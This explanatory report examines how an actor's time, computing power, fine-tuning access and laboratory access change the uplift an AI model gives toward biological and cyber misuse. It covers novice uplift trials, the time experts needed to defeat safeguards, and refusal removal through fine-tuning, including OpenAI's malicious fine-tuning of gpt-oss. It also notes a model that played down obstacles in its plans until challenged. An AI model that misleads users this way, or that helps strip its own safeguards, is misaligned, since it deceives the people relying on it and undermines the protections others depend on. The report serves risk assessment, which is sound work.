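# How an actor's time, computing power, fine-tuning access and laboratory access change the misuse threat from one AI model

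## What uplift is and why it differs between users of one model

In AI safety, uplift means how much more likely an actor is to succeed with an AI model than without it. Researchers, governments and AI companies use the word mostly about misuse, such as help with biological or chemical weapons or with breaking into computer systems. The models are mainly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks. Several companies have already added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert advisers.

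How much uplift a model gives depends on who is using it. A novice, meaning someone with little or no practical experience in the field, might have thirty minutes and a chat window. A well-funded team might have several trained people, weeks to spend, a laboratory, and its own copy of the same model, which it has trained further on material of its choosing. Even if both have the same goal, we can infer little about the team from a test in which the novice fails, or about the novice from a test in which the team succeeds.

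### What the model can do and what the user gets from it

Misuse assessments involve three quantities that are easy to confuse: what the model can do, what a given actor can get from it, and how much that help adds to what the actor could do without the model.

A model's best answers can be much better than those a user typically gets. In 2025, Anthropic reported testing its model Claude Opus 4 on questions written by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about the unusual biological knowledge used to engineer harmless organisms. The model's mean score was 0.45, but the score was 0.81 when Anthropic sampled thirty answers to each question and counted only the best one. Anthropic considered the mean the more faithful measure, because a hypothetical adversary could not tell which of the thirty answers was right. That reasoning holds for a user who cannot check the answers. A team with a specialist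 who can recognise a good answer, or a laboratory to test one, would presumably score somewhere between the two figures.

Elicitation is the field's term for getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes careful prompting, connecting the model to tools, repeated attempts and further training. Actors differ in how much of this they can do and, as the thirty answers suggest, in whether they can recognize a good result.

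Measuring what a model's help adds requires a comparison. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources. The other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and graders scored its plans much higher. The internet was the baseline because it is the easiest alternative for anyone to reach. Anthropic calls such written exercises imperfect proxies for actually acquiring a weapon, which also takes materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in text.

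Actors differ widely in what they can do without AI. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes these differences as of autumn 2023. People with no scientific background could already learn the basic concepts from school courses, videos and free online material, though only some of these sources included hands-on laboratory training. A chatbot saved them the work of finding, choosing and combining sources. Trained scientists could already reproduce known pathogens from the published literature, so for them a chatbot mainly sped up routine tasks. The chatbots of 2023 are long out of date. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a virology troubleshooting test. Batalis's description of what each group can do without AI is much less dated, and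 any estimate of uplift still has to start from that baseline.

### Routes of access

What an actor can get from a model also depends on how the actor accesses it. The five main routes leave different combinations of safeguards (refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring) in place.

| Route | What the user can do | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type requests and upload files | Refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring |
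| Programming interface (API) | Send requests in bulk from the user's own software and connect the model to other tools | The same kinds as in the chat window |
| Fine-tuning service | Train a version of the model further on chosen data, on the developer's computers | Filters, account checks and monitoring, plus any screening of the training data; the new training may weaken refusals |
| Downloaded weights | Run, copy, alter and pass on the model | Only the refusals learned in training, which the user can train away |
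| Stolen weights | The same as with downloaded weights, for a model that the developer meant to keep | The same as with downloaded weights |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The sharpest break in the table comes where the weights leave the developer's computers. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before that point, a developer can update its filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a user or shut the whole system down. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on its more capable models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. After that point, the developer can do none of this. Users can switch off any filter outside the model and use fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen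 data or tasks) to remove the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall or contain a model once people have downloaded it.

Stolen weights are a separate case because they can give a company's best model to someone the company would never have served. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into, from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief avoids the much larger cost of training, for which RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4.

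Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. An actor who lacks these may still sell the recipe to one who has them.

An actor who cannot steal a model faces a trade-off between capability and freedom from safeguards. Most of the strongest models are behind a company's safeguards. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, lack that outer protection but are six months to a year behind, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Zhang cites. Using downloaded weights also takes hardware and some technical skill. The novice with half an hour will therefore probably use the chat window and face all of the developer's safeguards, while the well-funded team can choose how it gets access.

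### Describing the actor

Because uplift differs between users, an assessment has to specify which actor it covers. An actor profile lists that actor's skill, time, money, computing power, model access and facilities. RAND's 2024 report already has a scale for resources, which sorts attacks on computer systems into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the scale in full.

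| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
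| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has much less money and expertise but does have access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
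| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state resources |

The steps between levels are uneven. The budget grows a hundredfold and the headcount tenfold from OC2 to OC3, but the headcount does not change from OC1 to OC2. The novice with thirty minutes falls below OC1, which assumes several days and some professional expertise. The levels describe operations rather than organisations, so a national intelligence agency may well put only an OC4 effort into a routine target.

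RAND built the scale for people trying to steal model weights, which limits its use elsewhere. The specialists it describes are mostly security people, and it has no entry for a laboratory. It also combines funding, skill, headcount and access into a single ranking, a simplification that RAND acknowledges. At OC3, for example, a disgruntled employee with almost no money is on the same level as a criminal syndicate because defending against either costs about the same.

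Zhang rates actors separately on six attributes, each with its own tiers: technical skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from under a day to over six months. Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have actually spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. There is little data on expensive attacks, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

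Two of Zhang's profiles show why the separation is useful. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone over several months, with a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds, rented infrastructure and a good command of AI tools, who know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. Both could be called "moderately capable", but they need different help from a model. The researcher has little use for explanations of biology but might gain from help with planning and logistics, whereas the criminals need knowledge about their target.

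Anthropic defines its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger protections, partly by who the model would help. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones for well-resourced teams. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* reports that Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos/Fable 5 that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic also concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2. Because CB-1 and CB-2 differ in both the actor and the weapon, the two findings on Mythos/Fable 5 do not isolate the effect of the actor's resources.

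### Two ways to state uplift

Let P stand for the probability that one particular actor succeeds. Uplift can then be a difference or a ratio:

- Difference: P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)
- Ratio: P(success with the model) ÷ P(success without the model)

Uplift has to be measured by comparing the same actor with and without the model, not a novice with the model against an expert without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) expresses this uplift as a ratio and calls it "efficacy uplift". The paper distinguishes it from "volume uplift", the growth in the number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims.

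Uplift can also be negative, if a model misleads its user or wastes their time. Murray and colleagues estimated lower expected harm with 2025-level AI in two of nine attack scenarios. However, the estimates came from a language model simulating security experts, and the team traced some of the drop to the narrow ranges those simulated experts gave, so the result is weak evidence that AI hindered anyone.

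Uplift can be measured against what an actor could do without any AI, or against what they could do without this model but with every other available tool. The second comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds beyond existing tools, including other models. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, 5% with a model that anyone can already download, and 6% with a new model. The new model gives five percentage points of uplift over the internet alone and one point of marginal risk.

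*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this idea into a procedure for judging open-weight releases. The assessor specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence of what the release would add. Finally, the assessor asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines. Zhang adds that when two laboratories assume different actors, each measures the increase in risk from a different baseline, so their results cannot be compared.

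Relying on marginal risk alone can hide a gradual increase in total risk. If each new model is acceptable as long as it is only slightly riskier than the last, ten releases can each add one percentage point without any of them looking alarming. Anthropic raised this concern about its own comparison of Claude Opus 4 with an earlier model on the SecureBio questions, so it did not treat a similar score as strong evidence of safety. It makes sense to report both the increase over existing tools and the increase over no AI at all.

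### An invented project in four stages

Most harmful projects have several stages, and the actor has to get through all of them. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of overall success by multiplying together the chance of passing each stage, given that the actor has passed the earlier ones. The example below applies this rule to invented numbers.

| Stage | Novice without the model | Novice with the model | Expert team without the model | Expert team with the model |
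|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working out a plan | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2. Getting supplies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3. Practical work | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 4. Finishing the project | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole project | 0.5% | 4% | 53.9% | 57.2% |

Whether the model helps the novice much more than the expert team depends on the measure. The novice's ratio is 8 and the team's is 1.06, so by that measure the model helps the novice greatly and the experts hardly at all, which is what people commonly say about AI and misuse. But the differences are nearly equal, at 3.5 percentage points for the novice and 3.3 for the team. Over a hundred attempts of each kind, one would expect three or four extra successes from the novices and about three from the teams.

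The ratios differ partly because no chance of success can exceed 100%. A team that already succeeds 53.9% of the time could not have a ratio above 1.86 even with a perfect model, while the novice's ratio could in principle reach 200. We should therefore expect a small ratio for experts with any model, however capable, so a small ratio is weak evidence that the model is harmless in their hands. The difference between the chances with and without the model is also limited, but for this team it could be as large as 46 percentage points.

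*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a related argument about states and groups with similar means. Their relative uplift may be lower because they are already so capable, but a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialists, private data and advanced facilities. This argument is not based on measurement, but the arithmetic above shows that it is coherent.

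Published uplift results are often ratios. A table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio of 2.53 could mean a rise from 1% to about 2.5% or from 30% to about 76%, and readers can't tell which without the baseline. Ratios can also compare scores for written plans, and a plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

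The example also shows how a bottleneck limits uplift. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, which for the novice is 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8. If the model doesn't help with the practical work, and the third stage stays at 0.1, the novice's chance rises only to 2% and the overall ratio falls to 4. If the novice cannot do the practical work at all, even with the model, the third stage is zero and so is the overall chance, however good the model's plan is.

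Murray and colleagues concede that their rule simplifies real projects by treating every step as a clean success or failure and leaving out steps that help without being necessary. Some stages can also be passed in more than one way, which changes how the chances combine. If either of two independent routes, A and B, is enough and the actor can try both, the chance of getting through is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). An actor with no chance by one route may still have a fair chance by the other.

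A novice can get such a route by paying a skilled person to do the practical work. Suppose this raises the chance of success at the third stage from 0.1 to 0.7, with or without the model, and the model helps only with the plan, raising the chance at the first stage from 0.2 to 0.8 as before. The model's help then raises the novice's overall chance from 3.5% to 14%, a gain of 10.5 points. For a novice working alone, the same help raises it from 0.5% to 2%, a gain of 1.5 points. The model multiplies the overall chance by 4 in both cases, but it adds seven times as many percentage points when the novice hires the skilled person.

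## What time adds, from half an hour to several weeks

Of all the resources in an actor profile, time is the one a novice is most likely to have. Someone who gives up after half an hour gets only the model's first answers. Someone who carries on for a weekend can learn what to ask, compare the answers of several models, correct mistakes and try again after a refusal. (This is the user's own time. A model can also run for hours unattended, but that costs computing power.)

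More time does not always mean more uplift, because it also helps people who have no model. Let P₁(t) be an actor's chance of success after time t with the model, and P₀(t) the same actor's chance after the same time without it. Uplift then depends on t:

U(t) = P₁(t) − P₀(t)

Suppose a novice with half an hour has a 5% chance of finishing some task alone and a 30% chance with a model. After a month, the chances might be 60% alone, because the novice has taken a course, and 65% with the model. Uplift has fallen from 25 percentage points to 5. On this task the model mostly saves time, which matters far more to an actor in a hurry than to a patient one. On a task where the novice can make no progress alone, even in a month, any progress made with the model in that time is uplift.

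Models can write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Experiments on people are needed to show whether models also help novices do things they could not do with more time alone.

### Novices with up to thirteen hours

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult computer-based biology tasks. Participants in the control condition could use the internet, with AI search summaries switched off. The others could also use as many language models as they liked, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were leading models in the first half of 2025 and are now well behind.

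Ten of the participants, most of them with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, worked through questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, took on the longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with models or without. The time limit was an hour and a half per question on four of the sets, and up to thirteen hours on the longest task. Every thirty minutes participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last submission.

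Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A 5% chance corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a chance of about 18%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which puts accuracy with models between about 12% and 27% if we treat the 5% as exact.

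The UK AI Security Institute reports a similar result. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group using the internet alone. This is also an odds ratio, so it overstates how many times as likely the group with models was to succeed, unless success was rare in both groups.

Three of the tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues cover virology and molecular biology, and these three also have expert scores.

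| Test | Novices without models (up to 90 minutes per question) | Novices with models (up to 90 minutes per question) | Experts without models (15 to 30 minutes per question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Below 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.325 |

The scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists typically four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. Luck may therefore account for much of the 5% that novices scored on the virology test without models.

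### How the gap changed over the hours

The half-hourly answers are the closest thing in the literature to a measurement of U(t). On the three tests in the table, Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for partly correct answers, and by that measure the novices with models were already ahead at the first checkpoint. On most of the eight sets, their scores then kept rising while the scores of novices without models stayed largely flat, so over a few hours extra time mainly helped the novices with models.

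One reason for caution is that participants decided when to stop, so those still working after ninety minutes may have differed from those who gave up after thirty, either in persistence or in the difficulty of their question. We can also infer little about a month of work from a flat line over an hour or two. One participant without models watched a whole video course to understand a single standard program, which is a sensible way to start for someone with several weeks but not for someone with a deadline that afternoon.

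Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, says in its own summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer and more complex tasks. This is limited evidence about the effect of time, because the long tasks also differ from the short ones in subject and difficulty, and the longest task showed no gap in the models' favour.

Extra hours were not always enough either. On one of three coding tasks with a five-hour limit, models raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. On another, the groups with and without models both scored zero, a small real example of the bottleneck described earlier, where one impossible stage cancels the help a model gives with the others.

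### What the participants did with the time

Participants spent part of their time learning what to ask. One participant on the longest task got only generic suggestions at first, then got the detail the task required by asking a more precise question. Someone with a thirty-minute limit might have stopped at the generic suggestions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, addressed this problem by giving every participant a four-hour introduction to language models before the trial began.

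Participants also spent time checking the models' answers. In their notes, 83.1% of those with models described trying to verify an answer, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model to believe. One noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and looked for outside sources to settle it. This kind of checking takes some time and at least two models, but no laboratory and very little money.

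Error correction may have been the benefit that participants noticed least. With models, the share of written responses in which a participant found and fixed a major mistake rose by an estimated 37 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may account for more of the improvement in scores than explanations or fact-finding, although only 12% of responses named error detection as the most useful kind of help and 35% named explanations of concepts. The 37-point estimate is rough, because its confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points and a language model sorted the responses into categories.

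### Why the models often did better alone

On several tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. The best model working alone scored 0.492 on the molecular biology test, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the model scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422.

The most likely reason is that, as with the thirty sampled answers to SecureBio's questions, a novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks three models and gets two different answers has to choose between them without knowing enough to choose well. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better, so novices probably turned some right answers into wrong ones when they changed them on their own judgement.

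The comparison is also a little unfair to the participants, because the "best model" on each test was identified only after marking. Participants did not know which model that would be, and they spread their questions over many models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro handling about a third of all messages. On the human pathogen test, novices scored about the same as the average model (0.413 versus 0.411).

Novices with models clearly beat the models alone on one set of very hard short-answer questions, Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 0.278 against the best model's 0.211. But a few participants had found questions from this set posted in full online, so the result may overstate how well the novices did. The researchers stopped collecting data on the set early for that reason.

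Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that a novice cannot rely on the model without checking its answers. In its red-team exercises, experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous plans out of a version without safeguards. The model gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised its plans. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch errors that other users carried forward.

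These findings fit together if time spent checking a model's answers helps experts more than novices. An expert's objections to an answer are more often right, so an extra hour improves the expert's plan more. A novice with as much time as an expert would therefore still be far behind.

A novice may not notice this. Participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident, compared with about 35% for those without models. The models improved people's judgement of their own answers, but not enough to make that judgement reliable. Misplaced confidence only loses a mark in a test, but in a real project it could lead someone to work for weeks on a plan that can't succeed.

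### How fair the comparison with experts is

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four tests for which they had expert scores. The experts, however, had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. According to the study's appendix, the novices had up to an hour and a half per question on all three tests in the table, three to six times as long. They could stop early, so the limit overstates the time some of them used.

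The novices therefore had two advantages over the experts, models and more time, and we cannot determine from the scores how much each contributed. Time alone was not enough for novices, since those without models had the same ninety minutes and did far worse than the experts on both the virology and the human pathogen tests.

But an expert can do more with an extra hour than a novice can. One participant without models complained that the internet sources were far too complex to understand, but a virologist could have read them. Given ninety minutes, the experts, who trailed by 5.5 percentage points on the virology test and 10 on the human pathogen test, might well have closed the first gap and perhaps the second.

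Given several models and an hour and a half, people without training in biology answered hard laboratory questions about as well as specialists who were working quickly and without AI. That is a remarkable result, but the comparison does not measure how those novices would do against a specialist who had the same models and the same time.

### The task where both groups had the key paper

The longest task was a six-part virology design exercise with a thirteen-hour limit. It showed no clear uplift, though uplift should have been largest there if it simply grew with time. The group with models scored 0.534 and the group without scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. The scores of the group with models fell slightly as the hours went by.

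Both groups first had up to two hours to study the published paper describing the method behind the task. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, because participants had to understand a paper instead of finding it, so models could help less. Having the paper raised P₀, the chance of success without a model. One participant without models said an LLM seemed less necessary here than on other tasks, because there was less information to find and summarise.

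If that explanation is right, the models helped novices elsewhere largely by finding the right source quickly. An actor who gets the same source from a colleague, or finds it in a few weeks of reading, would then gain less from the model. This would be the first of the two patterns at the start of this section, in which uplift shrinks as the actor's preparation improves.

The evidence for the explanation is weak, however. No group attempted the task without the paper, so nobody knows how large the gap between the groups would have been without it. Only about fifteen people took part, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models. The group with models also did better on one part of the task and worse on three others, which the average hides. The researchers accidentally left a required instruction out of the last part, but it was missing for both groups, so it does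 not explain why they scored alike.

### Trying again after a refusal

A refusal ends the attempt for a user who has no time to spare, but a user with a free day can try a new request or another model. A safeguard's effectiveness therefore depends partly on how long it delays the user.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. They inferred this from free-text notes, counting everyone except the 10.4% who described struggling with refusals or filters. None of the suggested topics for the notes mentioned safeguards, so the 89.6% could include participants who met a refusal, switched to another model and didn't mention it. Many of the questions also resemble ones a legitimate researcher might ask, which models have less reason to refuse.

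When the researchers ran four models on the longest task with no human involved, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant with access to all four could still have used the other two. This is a strong reason to test novices with several models at once, as this study did, because a novice given only one model can't turn to another when it refuses.

Defeating a model's safeguards now takes much longer, at least for the best-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes of expert work to defeat the safeguards on one leading model, and over seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, where protection is strongest, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer. Its testers still defeated the safeguards of every system they examined, and basic attacks worked on some recent models.

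A delay of seven expert hours stops someone with thirty minutes, and probably most novices, but it is a day's work for a team that has a specialist and weeks to work. Taking longer is riskier for the attacker because each further attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account, unless the attacker has downloaded the weights.

### From two days to several weeks

Before the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best-known trials of this kind were Anthropic's two-day planning exercises, described earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, the groups had 8 to 10 members, whom Anthropic hired through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

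These trials were an important step, but they provide little evidence about the effect of time. Both groups had the same two days, so each trial measures U(t) at only one point and can't show whether it was rising or falling. The groups were also so small that one person could noticeably change the average. If nine people score 0.2 and the tenth scores 0.9, the average is 0.27, about a third higher than without the tenth person. Participants had only one model, whereas a real actor could have used several.

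*Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one of Anthropic's later trials, in which participants wrote virology protocols. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, about a third fewer than the 6.6 made by those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Somebody would still have to find the remaining errors.

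In its most recent exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models, rather than waiting for the biologists to learn how to work with a model. The teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants judged that the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team attempted it without one, so that judgment was not tested.

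Evidence from longer periods is scarcer. The laboratory trial gave everyone the same eight weeks, so it can't compare people who had more time with people who had less. The UK AI Security Institute found in its own laboratory studies that novices who used the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. The extra use may have helped them, or more determined people may have both used the model more and done better.

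No published study appears to have varied time alone by randomly assigning people different amounts of it with the same model and task. Such an experiment would need at least four groups, one with the model and one without it for each of a short and a long period. The effect of time on uplift would be the uplift over the long period minus the uplift over the short one. A trial in which everyone had the model could show that people do better with more time, but not whether the model contributed to the improvement.

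The gap matters most for patient actors. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier, for example, works over several months, but the half-hourly scores, which are the most direct evidence on time, stop at thirteen hours.

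## What access to fine-tuning adds

An actor with several weeks and either a copy of a model's weights or an account with a developer's fine-tuning service can change the model as well as question it.

Fine-tuning can help a would-be attacker by removing a model's refusals, so that it gives help it was already able to give, or by adding ability in a particular field. Removing refusals is cheap, and people routinely do it to open-weight models. Adding ability takes suitable data, people who know how to train models, and money for computing power.

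### Removing refusals

Refusal training usually comes late, after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, and a little more training can undo it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that even safeguards designed to resist such tampering have consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on general benchmarks.

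Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but they can use altered models that other people publish. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 of these published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had compressed these into 8,164 further copies, in formats that run on home computers.

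Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how the model works internally, and about 89 new altered models appeared each month. After someone published a tool that automated this, the number rose to about 338 a month. Deleting the original upload of an altered model achieves little, because copies remain under other accounts and on other websites.

An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Downloads were spread very unevenly, with over 2.5 million for even the tenth most popular model, and one person or program can download the same model many times. Even so, the total of around 180 million suggests that far more people use altered models than make them.

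Ready-made models with their refusals removed matter most to actors with few resources. A well-funded team gains little from them because it could remove the refusals itself. A novice who lacks that skill can download an altered model, or sometimes use one without downloading it. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on altered models on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Of these, 110 mention the messaging service Telegram, where anyone who can type a message can use them. 10a Labs judged a quarter of the 1,643 applications explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous.

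The novice often gets a fairly weak model. About 41% of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but hundreds of times smaller than the largest open models. Removing refusals also adds no knowledge. A model that doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question may now give a wrong one instead of declining, and a novice may not notice.

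### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after retraining the model, so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

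OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skill, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Few real attackers would have had methods as good.

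For biology, the team rewarded the model for answering instead of refusing, trained it to use a web browser as it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions from public and in-house collections. The team also made new laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find, because in early tests the model was furthest behind human experts at this task. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this data.

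For cybersecurity, the model was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It could use a command line, standard security software and a web browser that blocked pages containing the solutions.

### Results in biology

The comparison covered a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests and three leading open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's best closed models.

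| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers on biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
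| TroubleshootingBench (problems with unpublished protocols) | Worse | Better than all three |

Whether the fine-tuned model beat human experts depended on the task. On the long written answers, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%, while the released model scored zero because it always refused. On finding errors in protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts' 54%, despite extra training in that skill.

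SecureBio ran four more tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models can do in biology but would not advance it substantially.

The other open models were tested without malicious fine-tuning, and most without a browser, so the study understates what an attacker could have got from them. The marginal risk from gpt-oss was therefore probably even smaller than the scores suggest, and the total risk from open models was probably larger.

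Most of the gain in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of copies of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. Much of what the assumed attacker would have paid for was therefore soon free to anyone who could download a copy and connect it to a search tool.

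### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning barely changed cyber scores. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and neither version beat o3. The team also tested models on five emulated computer networks that require an attacker to carry out several steps in sequence. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison but expected that a security professional could complete all five networks and most of the challenges.

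Removing refusals and browsing the web had both helped in biology, but they did little for the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try its browser 74% of the time, and browsing produced something useful in only 4% of cases. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general skills of this kind, so there was little left to improve by training it further on hacking puzzles.

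This is evidence that even a large budget may add little ability to a model that its developer has already trained extensively. The evidence is limited because the cyber training set was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also did not train the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from its original training data, and it suggests that doing so might help an attacker.

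### Voting and repeated attempts

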